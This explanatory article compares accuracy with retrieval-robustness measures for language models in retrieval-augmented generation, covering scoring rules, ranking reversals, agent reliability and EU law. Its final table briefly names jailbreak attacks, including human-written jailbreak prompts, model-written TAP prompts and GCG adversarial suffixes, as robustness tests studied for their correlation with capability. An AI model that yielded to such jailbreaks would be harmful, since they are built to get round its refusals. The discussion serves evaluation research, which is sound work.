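# Reporting Robustness Alongside Accuracy When Comparing Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

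## How models are compared in retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for material on a question and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Developers adopted RAG because a model's training data doesn't cover later events, and because even very large models are unreliable on rare facts. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists medical question answering, legal drafting, educational chatbots and summaries of financial reports among the uses of RAG. Developers usually choose a model for such a system from a ranking by accuracy, the share of test questions that each model answers correctly. Some researchers hold that accuracy should be reported with a measure of retrieval robustness, the degree to which a model's answers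 stay as good when the system adds retrieval, retrieves more documents, reorders them or returns worse ones.

### From the question to the answer

"Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?" is typical of the short factual questions in RAG tests. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure for answering it. Beforehand, the operator converts the documents to plain text, cuts them into chunks and runs each chunk through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the retriever (the search component) returns the k chunks with the closest vectors, ranked by similarity. The number k is the retrieval size. The system then puts the question and the k chunks into one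 prompt, usually with brief instructions, and the language model writes its answer.

Researchers call each chunk of text a document, though it can be as short as a paragraph. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) split 6 million Wikipedia articles into 20 million such documents for *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*.

At this point the model can draw its answer from the documents in the prompt or from what it retained from training, and the two can disagree. The question about Jason comes from *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Without documents, the model answered correctly (Steve Burton), but it answered wrongly when given a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character named Cooper Barrett. The passage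 mentions a Jason, which may be why the search ranked it highly, but it has no bearing on who plays the part.

The prompt's instructions also matter. Gao and colleagues note that a prompt may let the model use its own knowledge or restrict it to the documents. If the prompt restricts it to the documents, a model that ignores the passage and answers "Steve Burton" from memory is factually correct but has not followed the instructions.

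### Scoring an answer

A tester needs a reference answer for each question and a rule for comparing the model's output with it. The strictest rule is exact match, which scores an output 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Steve Burton", the output "It is Steve Burton" scores 0. A more lenient rule is the word-overlap F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the output). "It is Steve Burton" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

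Substring matching counts an output as correct if it contains the reference answer. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this rule exact matching, so the name alone does not show which rule a paper used. If the reference is "Steve Burton", substring matching would accept the wrong answer "Steve Burton has left the show and someone else has the part" and reject the correct answer "S. Burton".

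Many testers now use a second language model as a judge, which reads the question, the reference answer and the output, and decides whether the two answers agree in meaning. Cao and colleagues combine this method with string matching on their short-answer questions. They count an output as correct if it contains the reference, and send any other output to three judge models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), which decide by majority. The judges can therefore accept a correct answer in unusual words, but a wrong answer that happens to contain the right name is counted as correct without being judged. For long answers, Cao and colleagues instead counted the two-word sequences shared with the reference, because using models to judge every output would have cost too much.

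Task accuracy is the average of these scores over all questions under a stated retrieval condition. Cao and colleagues write f(q, k, o) for the score on question q with k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) for the score on the same question with no documents. Averaging f(q, 0) over the questions gives the no-retrieval baseline. Comparing accuracy with retrieval to this baseline is meaningful only if both use the same questions and scoring rule.

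Adding documents can raise or lower a model's accuracy relative to its baseline. When Yoran and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B the top result of a Google search, the model beat its baseline on three of five question sets. It did worse on the other two, whose questions call for unstated reasoning steps or rough estimates. A randomly chosen passage lowered accuracy on all five.

A published accuracy figure may also come from one condition or be an average over many. Cao and colleagues ran every question with six retrieval sizes (from 5 to 100 documents), three document orders and two retrievers, and they report task performance as the mean over all 36 combinations. A model with a higher mean than another could still perform worse at the one setting a company uses.

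### What can change between two tests

The wording of the query is the first thing a user varies, and its effect is hard to isolate. Rewording a question changes the prompt the model reads, and it also changes the question's vector, so the retriever may return different documents. Some systems rewrite the user's question to improve the search.

The number and order of the documents are easier to control, because the tester can hold the question fixed. Cao and colleagues used three orders: the retriever's ranking, the same ranking reversed, and the ranking from a reranker, a separate model that sorts the documents again. The reversed order is useful in practice because it puts the best match at the end of the prompt, next to where the answer begins.

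What the documents contain varies most of all. For the question about Jason the main possibilities look like this:

| Documents in the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Relevant | A cast list with Steve Burton as Jason |
| Irrelevant, close to the topic | The passage on Jason Gerhardt |
| Irrelevant, random | A passage on Olympic boxing |
| False | The cast list with another actor's name put in |
| Contradictory | The true cast list beside the altered one |

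Cao and colleagues report that Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) found that random documents raised accuracy by up to 35%, while irrelevant documents that the retriever had scored highly did more harm. A test that uses random passages may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles the irrelevant but highly scored passages that a working search engine returns.

Retrieval is clean if the tester has not added errors to the documents, even if the search missed relevant documents. It is corrupted if the tester has altered documents to make them false, contradictory or uninformative.

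The way documents reach the model can also differ. Cao and colleagues tried letting the model decide whether to call a search tool. Claude and Gemini models called it more than 99% of the time, but GPT-5 called it only 33% of the time, so it answered without reading any documents in about two thirds of cases. Cao and colleagues therefore treat a model and its prompting strategy together as the system being tested.

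### Where the idea of retrieval robustness came from

In a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, Yoran and colleagues gave an early definition of a retrieval-robust model as one that does better with relevant retrieved context than without retrieval, and no worse with irrelevant context. They mainly wanted to make models more robust, so they fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. They reported that about 1,000 examples were enough to teach it to ignore the irrelevant ones, which they checked by comparing its accuracy with random passages to its accuracy without retrieval.

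Chen and colleagues cast the net wider with their Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), which has questions in English and Chinese, most of them drawn from what was then the latest news so that the models could not know the answers already. It tests four abilities:

- Noise robustness is the ability to find the answer among documents that are on the topic but lack it. For a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, a report on the 2021 prize is noise. The measure is accuracy.
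- Negative rejection is the ability to decline when no document has the answer, a behaviour also known as abstention. The measure is the share of such questions on which the model declines.
- Information integration is the ability to combine facts from several documents, as in a question that asks for the launch dates of both an app and its programming interface. The measure is again accuracy.
- Counterfactual robustness is the ability to notice and correct false statements in the documents, after a warning in the prompt that they may contain errors. Here the questions are ones the model can answer unaided.

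On the last of these, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents and 9% with falsified ones. Its measured abstention rate in English depended on the scoring rule, rising from 24.67% when only the prescribed sentence counted to 45% when a judge model checked for any sign of refusal.

These figures are for models from 2023 and don't show how current models behave. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) still uses the benchmark's four tasks, arguing that no other benchmark was built to test all four. Neither of the early papers has a separate robustness score of the kind discussed here. They measured accuracy under good and bad conditions and left the reader to compare. Cao and colleagues turned Yoran and colleagues' definition into scores that compare a model's results on each question across conditions.

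### Comparing two rankings

A second measure is useful for choosing a model only if it can change the choice. A ranking reversal occurs when two measures rank a pair of models in opposite orders. The noise test in RGB contains some reversals. Each prompt held five documents, and the table gives the English accuracy of four models when all five were useful and when four of the five were noise.

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Rank | Accuracy with noise | Rank |
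|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.33% | 1 | 76.00% | 1 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.33% | 2 | 57.33% | 4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.67% | 3 | 60.33% | 3 |
| BELLE-7B | 83.33% | 4 | 64.67% | 2 |

ChatGLM2-6B leads BELLE-7B by 8 points without noise and trails it by more than 7 with noise.

Two standard coefficients measure how far such rankings agree, and both run from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the opposite order). Kendall's τ compares the models in pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they disagree, so each discordant pair is one ranking reversal. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties, τ = (C − D) / (C + D). The four models here form six pairs. The three pairs that include ChatGPT are concordant because it comes first in both columns. The other three are discordant because the remaining models are in the opposite order, so τ = (3 − 3) /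 6 = 0.

Spearman's ρ depends on the number of places d that each model moves between the two rankings and on the number of models n: ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The four models here move 0, 2, 0 and 2 places, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

These coefficients need careful reading when few models are compared. Chen and colleagues tested two more models, which ranked second and third under both conditions. Including them raises τ to 0.6 and ρ to 0.77, although the results for the original four are unchanged. The coefficients also don't reflect the size of the gaps between models. Reversing the order of two nearly tied models lowers τ as much as reversing two that are ten points apart.

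### What comparisons report now

The FACTS Leaderboard is a set of public factuality tests for language models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in December 2025, and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the evaluations. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four parts, which test answers about images, answers from the model's own knowledge (Parametric), answers with a web-search tool (Search), and long answers that must stay within a supplied document (Grounding). The main score is the average accuracy across the four parts. For Parametric and Search, the paper also reports the hedging rate (the share of questions the model did not attempt) and the accuracy on attempted questions. For Search, it also reports the average number of searches.

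None of these columns shows what happens to an answer when the retrieval changes. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on Parametric and 73.2% on Search, but the first score is not a baseline for the second, because the two parts use different questions and Cheng and colleagues dropped from Search every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. All models use the same search engine but send it their own queries, so they may read different documents for the same question, and a high Search score can come from searching well or from reading the results well.

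Even within one part, models can rank differently on a secondary measure. On Parametric, OpenAI's o3 had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), though the gap was well within the margins of error of about two points on each score. GPT-5 was ahead on attempted questions alone (64.3% against 58.2%) because it declined to answer more often when unsure.

Model comparisons still relied on accuracy in 2026. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), reported one score per part in its March standings. GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76.17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both Search (85.56%) and Parametric (78.93%).

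Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, ranks models by faithfulness. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's leaderboards have tracked since 2023 how often models produce statements that the supplied text does not support. A model's faithfulness can differ from both its accuracy and its robustness. For example, if a cast list wrongly gives the role of Jason to another actor, a model that repeats the error is faithful to the document but gives a wrong answer.

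These tables show how often a model was right, or how closely it kept to its sources, under the conditions of one test. Cao and colleagues add robustness by plotting it and task performance on separate axes, and also by multiplying the two into a single score. Whether to report accuracy alone, accuracy with a separate robustness figure, or one combined score depends largely on how often the extra information would change which model someone chooses.

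## The case for reporting robustness beside accuracy

A company that runs a RAG system keeps changing it after choosing a model. It adds documents to the collection, puts more of them into each prompt or installs a reranker, and any of these changes can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Cao and colleagues, most of them at Bloomberg, argue that average accuracy gives too little warning of such errors. In May 2025 they proposed reporting three scores alongside it.

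Earlier researchers had shown that documents written to mislead a model often do so. Cao and colleagues wanted to measure the harm from ordinary search, so they left the documents as the search returned them. The revised version of their test has 1,891 questions, with 500 each from Natural Questions (Google queries), MS MARCO (Bing queries) and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several passages). The rest are 200 customer-support questions from WixQA and 191 scientific claims from SciFact-Open, which the model must judge as supported or not.

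### The three scores

As before, f(q, k, o) is the score with documents and f(q, 0) is the score without them. The test has |Q| questions, |K| retrieval sizes and |O| orders. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The no-degradation rate (NDR) is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval scores at least as well as the answer without it:

NDR = Σ 1[f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)] / (|Q| · |K| · |O|)

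The sum runs over every combination of question, size and order.

Retrieval size robustness (RSR) is the share of cases in which a larger retrieval size scores at least as well as every smaller one. With the sizes in ascending order k₁, k₂ and so on:

RSR = Σ 1[f(q, kᵢ, o) ≥ f(q, kⱼ, o) for every j < i] / (|Q| · (|K| − 1) · |O|)

The sum starts at the second size, because the smallest has nothing below it, and the answer without retrieval plays no part.

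Retrieval order robustness (ROR) depends on σ, the standard deviation of the scores that one question gets at one size across the different orders:

ROR = Σ (1 − 2σ) / (|Q| · |K|)

The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so doubling it puts ROR on a scale from 0 to 1. Cao and colleagues calculate all three scores for each of the two retrievers and average the results.

Take a question that the model answers correctly without retrieval, so that f(q, 0) = 1. The tester then tries three sizes in two orders, with these results:

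| | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed order | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the six answers match the baseline and two are worse, so NDR = 4/6. RSR requires four comparisons. In the original order, the answer at k = 10 fails because it is worse than the one at k = 5, and the answer at k = 25 passes because it is at least as good as both earlier ones. In the reversed order, k = 10 passes and k = 25 fails, so RSR = 2/4. For ROR, the two orders agree at k = 5 (σ = 0, score 1) and disagree at k = 10 and k = 25 (σ = 0.5, score 0 at each), so ROR = 1/3. Mean accuracy is also 4/6, but it equals NDR only because the baseline answer was correct.

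Suppose instead that the model had failed at k = 5 in both orders and succeeded everywhere else. Mean accuracy and NDR would still be 4/6, but RSR and ROR would both be 1. This second model needs more than five documents. Whether the first model answers correctly at 10 or 25 documents depends on their order, which mean accuracy does not show.

The real test uses three orders, so ROR cannot reach 0 when answers are scored as right or wrong. The largest possible disagreement is two answers against one, which gives σ = 0.47 and a score of 0.06. ROR is therefore close to the share of cases in which all three orders led to the same result, whether right or wrong.

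NDR and RSR count any fall as a failure, however small. This hardly matters on questions scored 0 or 1, because most comparisons are ties. But answers in WixQA are long and get fractional scores for word overlap, so ties are rare, and a fall from 0.41 to 0.40 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0. If such scores fluctuated at random, the second retrieval size would beat the first in half of cases, the third would be the best so far in a third of cases, and so on down to a sixth. With six sizes, RSR would average 0.29. The models scored around 0.47 on WixQA. The figure was much the same when Cao and colleagues had judge models count the reference facts in each answer to 50 of the questions, so word overlap alone does not explain the low scores. They attribute them to the variability of long answers.

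RSR is also strict because a single lucky success at k = 5 makes every failure at a later size count against the model. Cao and colleagues therefore tried a softer version, (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient between retrieval size and score. Their printed formula treats ties as zero, so a question that the model answers correctly at every size would get only 0.5, although they describe 1 as the score for a record without any drop. They also report that every model scores higher on the soft version than on the strict one, which could not happen under the printed formula, so they probably counted ties as rises.

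Across all five datasets combined, each of the 11 models in the revised paper scored above 75% on all three measures. Cao and colleagues call this surprisingly good, given how badly models had done with artificial documents. But an NDR of 80%, for example, would mean that one answer in five was worse than the model's answer without documents. They also describe NDR as a safety guarantee that retrieval will do no harm. That is too strong, because NDR is an average over one set of questions, sizes and orders.

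### Gains and losses behind one average

The main argument for these scores rests on simple arithmetic. When a tester adds retrieval, each question falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, gained (wrong without retrieval and right with it) or lost (right without retrieval and wrong with it). The first two groups contribute equally to both accuracy figures and cancel out. For N questions this leaves:

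accuracy with retrieval − no-retrieval baseline = (gained − lost) / N

A rise from 60% to 70% therefore fixes the difference between gains and losses at 10 per 100 questions, and leaves their sizes open. Two models with the same accuracy before and after could look like this:

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without retrieval | 60 | 60 |
| Correct with retrieval | 70 | 70 |
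| Gained | 12 | 25 |
| Lost | 2 | 15 |
| Gain rate | 30% | 62.5% |
| Loss rate | 3.3% | 25% |
| NDR at this one setting | 98% | 85% |

The gain rate is a share of the 40 questions that the model got wrong without retrieval, and the loss rate is a share of the 60 that it got right. With retrieval, the model gets only 30 questions wrong. These include every lost question, so the two accuracy figures are consistent with any number of losses from 0 to 30.

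The difference matters most when adding retrieval to an assistant that people already use. Suppose a firm's staff have learned which questions the assistant handles well, so they trust those answers and check the rest. Adding retrieval makes 15 of the 60 trusted answers wrong with model B, compared with 2 with model A, and nothing prompts the staff to start checking them. Model B's 25 new correct answers partly make up for this, but they are on questions where the staff were already checking.

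A developer who plans to improve the system may prefer model B on the basis of the same table. With retrieval, without it, or both, model A answers 72 of the 100 questions correctly and model B answers 85. If the developer could predict which questions retrieval will spoil and skip the search for those, the models would reach these scores. Some RAG designs attempt this. Cao and colleagues mention Adaptive-RAG, which chooses between no search, one search and several according to how complex the question is. The less robust model can therefore be the better starting point, so how much a high NDR should count depends on the developer's plans for the model.

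For a new service that always retrieves, the table may not matter. Its users never see the answers the models give without documents, and models A and B are right equally often. People who would report accuracy alone have cases like this in mind.

The same arithmetic applies to any other change in retrieval. If a company changes its ranking method, the model might correctly answer ten questions in a hundred that it previously got wrong, and miss ten that it previously got right. Accuracy would stay the same, even though a fifth of the answers had changed between right and wrong. Cao and colleagues recommend ROR for systems whose document ranking is imperfect, and RSR for those whose operators hope to improve results by retrieving more.

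In all such counts, a model that gives varying answers to an identical prompt will gain and lose correct answers between two runs even if the retrieval is unchanged. Cao and colleagues ran each set-up once, so the losses they report include an unknown number that retrieval did not cause.

### What perfect robustness might be worth

Cao and colleagues also tried to estimate how many points of accuracy robustness is worth. For each question and retrieval size, they kept the best output the model produced at that size or any smaller one, with the retrieved documents in any order. They call the average score of these outputs the oracle performance. It shows how a model would do if retrieving more documents never made its answer worse.

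In the first version of the paper, the gain was about 12 points for both Mistral-Large and OpenAI's o3-mini. In the revision, it is 8 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Qwen-4B, a small open model that comes close to GPT-5 on this measure. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign of how much retrieval robustness matters.

That conclusion is stronger than the method supports, because the method uses the reference answer to pick the best output. With one retriever, there are three outputs to pick from at k = 5 and 18 at k = 100. A program that judged the claims in SciFact-Open by tossing a coin would be right half the time, but if someone with the answer key kept the best of 18 tosses for each claim, it would be right almost every time. A language model's outputs are far less independent than coin tosses, so the inflation will be smaller, but some of those 8 to 15 points must come from having many tries.

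The oracle figure also assumes that every disagreement between orders is resolved in favour of the right answer, but a high ROR doesn't require this. ROR is high when a model's answers are equally good in every order, even if they are all wrong. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly in one order out of three. The oracle counts the question as correct, but training the model to be consistent could just as well make it wrong in all three orders, which would raise ROR to 1 for that question and lower accuracy.

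The 8 points for GPT-5 are therefore best read as an upper limit on what steadier answers could add, across the sizes and orders tested. The figures still show that models often fail on questions they can answer when the search results are selected or ordered differently. A fairer estimate of the value of robustness would need a rule that an operator can apply without the answer key, such as taking the answer that most orders produce.

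### The wider argument about averages

A more general form of the case comes from research on AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out tasks in several steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an average success rate does not tell users when a system will fail. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the same 40%, its operator can identify those tasks and avoid giving them to it. That isn't possible with an agent that has the same success rate but fails on different tasks each time. They cite New York City's chatbot for businesses, which gave differing wrong answers when ten journalists asked it the same question. In *New Paper*, their newsletter account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and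 reliability concerns their nature, and they want developers to report both.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how rare and how mild its harmful errors are). To measure consistency they run each task several times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, then:

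consistency = (2p − 1)²

If an agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score of 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². An agent that passes a task in all five runs or in none scores 1. Four passes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks, so an agent that always fails the same 40% of tasks and always passes the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of passing each task scores 0.04.

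Readers found an error in the formula in the February 2026 preprint. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so an agent that passed four times out of five scored no better than one that passed three times. The published version uses the corrected formula.

Rabanser and colleagues say that their measures are independent of accuracy, but the corrected formula doesn't fully support this. An agent with average accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², the value it gets when it is equally likely to succeed on every task. This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. Reporting consistency beside accuracy can therefore add much more information about a mediocre agent than about an excellent one.

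Their robustness measures divide accuracy under altered conditions (reworded instructions, tool failures and changes of data format) by accuracy under normal ones, and cap the result at 1. Because these are ratios of averages, gains can again cancel out losses. An agent that loses 15 tasks and gains 15 others when someone rewords the instructions gets a perfect score. The method of Cao and colleagues is better on this point because it compares results question by question.

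The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 tasks whose answer keys other researchers had verified. They ran every task five times. Accuracy rose steadily from older models to newer ones, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

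Part of this lag may come from the scales. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails five tasks in six can thus score 0.69 for reliability, partly because consistent failure counts as consistency, and its score can then rise by at most 0.31.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and overall reliability, calculated from that table's 15 rows, is about 0.88, so a buyer would rank the agents in nearly the same order using either column. The correlation between accuracy and robustness alone is only about 0.5. The agent with the highest robustness, 0.99, had an accuracy of 50.3%. However, most agents score above 0.9 on robustness, so small differences can move an agent several places in that ranking.

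Rabanser and colleagues agree that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway if it were always right, but they reply that current models are far from this on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder. In the newsletter, they suggest that reliability would stop mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They also concede that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and that reliability may be improving quickly even if accuracy has improved faster. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years, but Rabanser and colleagues doubt that it will.

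The study's reasoning applies to RAG better than its data do. Question-answering systems, like agents, can have equal average scores but fail in different ways. Running each test several times would also help separate the effect of a changed document from ordinary variation between runs. But none of the study's alterations changed what a search returned. Most of the agents also coped well with tool failures and changed formats, and only rewording separated them clearly. Slow progress in consistency and in predicting which tasks they would fail limited their reliability more than a lack of robustness did. The study therefore supports repeated testing of RAG systems more directly than it supports a retrieval robustness score.

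How much robustness matters depends on whether a person reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that moderate reliability may be enough for tools such as search assistants, because a person reviews the results. A customer-service chatbot's answers reach customers without that review.

Engineers who study reliability in other industries have reached a similar position. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that average benchmark accuracy measures only a system's capability, and they treat retrieval as part of the function that must work dependably. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. They add that evidence about a system expires when its model, tools or document collection changes. This applies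 to robustness scores as much as to accuracy, so an NDR measured on Wikipedia is weak evidence of how robust a system will be when it retrieves from a company's own maintenance manuals.

### Accuracy and robustness in EU law

Supporters of a separate figure can also point to legislation. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would plausibly include a false or irrelevant document in the search results. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that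 may affect them.

The Act thus requires providers to achieve and disclose accuracy and robustness as separate properties, and a provider that reported only average accuracy under one retrieval condition would have trouble meeting Article 13. But the Act covers only high-risk systems, which leaves out many RAG applications, and robustness in the Act means much more than steady performance when retrieval changes.

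It also gives less detail on measuring robustness than on measuring accuracy. Both articles mention accuracy metrics, and Article 15 requires providers to declare them, but neither mentions robustness metrics. Article 15 asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for both properties. Listing accuracy and robustness in a law does not show that they vary independently or that each needs its own score. A provider might satisfy the wording by reporting NDR, RSR and ROR, or a table of plain accuracy under good and bad retrieval.

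The Princeton University group that conducted the agent study made a similar point in a comment on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The group wrote that current benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively, although NIST's framework document, AI 100-1, treats reliability properties as foundational.

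## The case for accuracy alone or for one combined score

Some critics of a separate robustness figure point out that accuracy already falls whenever retrieval spoils an answer, so reporting both counts the same failure twice. Others accept that robustness matters but would rather combine it with accuracy in one score. Someone choosing a model from two separate columns must still decide how much accuracy to trade for robustness, and a combined score settles that in advance.

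### Accuracy as an expected score

Users meet a mixture of retrieval conditions, from searches that find the answer to searches that miss it. Let w(s) be the share of questions that users ask under condition s, and a(s) the model's accuracy under that condition. The accuracy that users experience is then

A = Σ w(s) · a(s)

where the sum runs over all the conditions. If every wrong answer costs the same amount c, the expected cost per question is c(1 − A), and nothing else about the model affects it. The answers that retrieval spoils are already in the sum. A buyer who passes over a model with 78% accuracy for a more robust one with 74% gets 40 more wrong answers per thousand questions and nothing in return.

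The reasoning is valid if the test reproduces the mix of conditions users encounter, all errors are equally harmful, and nobody benefits from knowing when errors will occur.

Testers often don't know the mixture. Suppose that model C is right 80% of the time when the search works and 40% of the time when it fails, while model D is right 74% and 64% of the time. Their overall accuracy depends on how often the search fails:

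| Share of searches that fail | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 73% |
| 20% | 72% | 72% |
| 30% | 68% | 71% |

A test with mostly good searches favours model C, which is the wrong choice for a company whose searches fail more than one time in five. The tester can deal with this without a robustness score by publishing accuracy under each condition, so that each company can apply its own weights. If the tester publishes only a single average, the company has to use the tester's weights. For example, the mean performance that Cao and colleagues report counts prompts with 5 documents as heavily as prompts with 100.

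A wrong answer also usually does more harm than admitting the system doesn't know. A scoring rule can reflect this by subtracting a penalty p for each wrong answer and nothing for abstention. Even a small penalty can change a ranking. In the Parametric part of the FACTS Leaderboard, o3 led GPT-5 by 1.3 points of accuracy but answered about 41% of all questions wrongly, against about 31% for GPT-5, which declined to answer more often. GPT-5 overtakes o3 once p exceeds 0.13, and at p = 1 it scores 24.8 points to o3's 16.1. This is still a single expected score, and it doesn't measure robustness.

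A robustness measure becomes necessary if the harm from an error depends on what the model would have answered without documents. Models A and B in the earlier example each gave 30 wrong answers, but retrieval caused 2 of model A's and 15 of model B's. If each error caused by retrieval did three times as much harm as any other error, because staff had trusted those answers, the total harm would be 34 units for model A (2 × 3 + 28) and 60 for model B (15 × 3 + 15).

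The cost of errors may also depend on when they occur. If a chatbot fails on 10% of questions every month, the support desk that takes over those questions can hire enough people to handle them. Another chatbot with the same yearly average might be 95% accurate for ten months and 65% accurate for the two months after a change to the document collection. In those two months, the desk would receive three and a half times as many failed questions as it had planned for. The formula c(1 − A) misses this because it assigns the same cost to every failure, whether or not anyone is free to handle it.

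### Whether robustness follows from capability

Another argument for reporting accuracy alone is empirical. If more capable models are nearly always more robust, ranking models by robustness will give much the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and testers could save the expense of measuring robustness.

The largest body of evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on images like its training data and on images from a different source. They fitted a straight line to the two accuracies after a probit transform, which stretches the 0-to-1 scale to run from minus to plus infinity. For 219 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on a later reconstruction of it, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variance in accuracy on the reconstruction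 (R² = 0.996). R² was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera sites, with an R² of 0.881 for models with prior training on ImageNet and 0.536 for models without it.

The pattern did not hold for tissue samples from breast cancer patients. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on new data.

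In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), the best-known early comparison for language models, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and described the correlation between accuracy and robustness as extremely strong on all of them. They attributed this partly to their measure of robustness, worst-case accuracy, which gives a model credit for a question only if it succeeds on every altered version, such as one with typing errors added. A model that gets few of the original questions right can hardly do well on this measure.

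Even so, some models changed rank. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on questions about stories (72.6%), but fell to 38.9% with the alterations. BLOOM ranked notably higher on robustness than on accuracy, and OPT and GLM roughly exchanged places. Liang and colleagues also tested models on yes-or-no questions with edits that change the meaning, so a model has to notice the edit to keep answering correctly. On these, GPT-J scored 55% on ordinary accuracy and 3.6% on robustness. A RAG system has to do something similar when an updated document changes the correct answer.

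Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a general test of whether a safety benchmark measures anything beyond capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and put them on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most across models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variance and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark, treating a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

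| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Examples written to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Typing errors, paraphrases, unrelated sentences | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word-level attacks | 0.458 |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts written to get round a model's refusals | −0.314 |
| TAP | Similar prompts written by another model | −0.428 |
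| GCG | A suffix found by automated search | −0.284 |

AdvGLUE alters questions from the ordinary benchmark GLUE, and the GLUE tasks it uses had a correlation of 0.617 with capability. Adding attacks therefore did not make the test less correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues warn against the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking two measures capture different things because they have different names.

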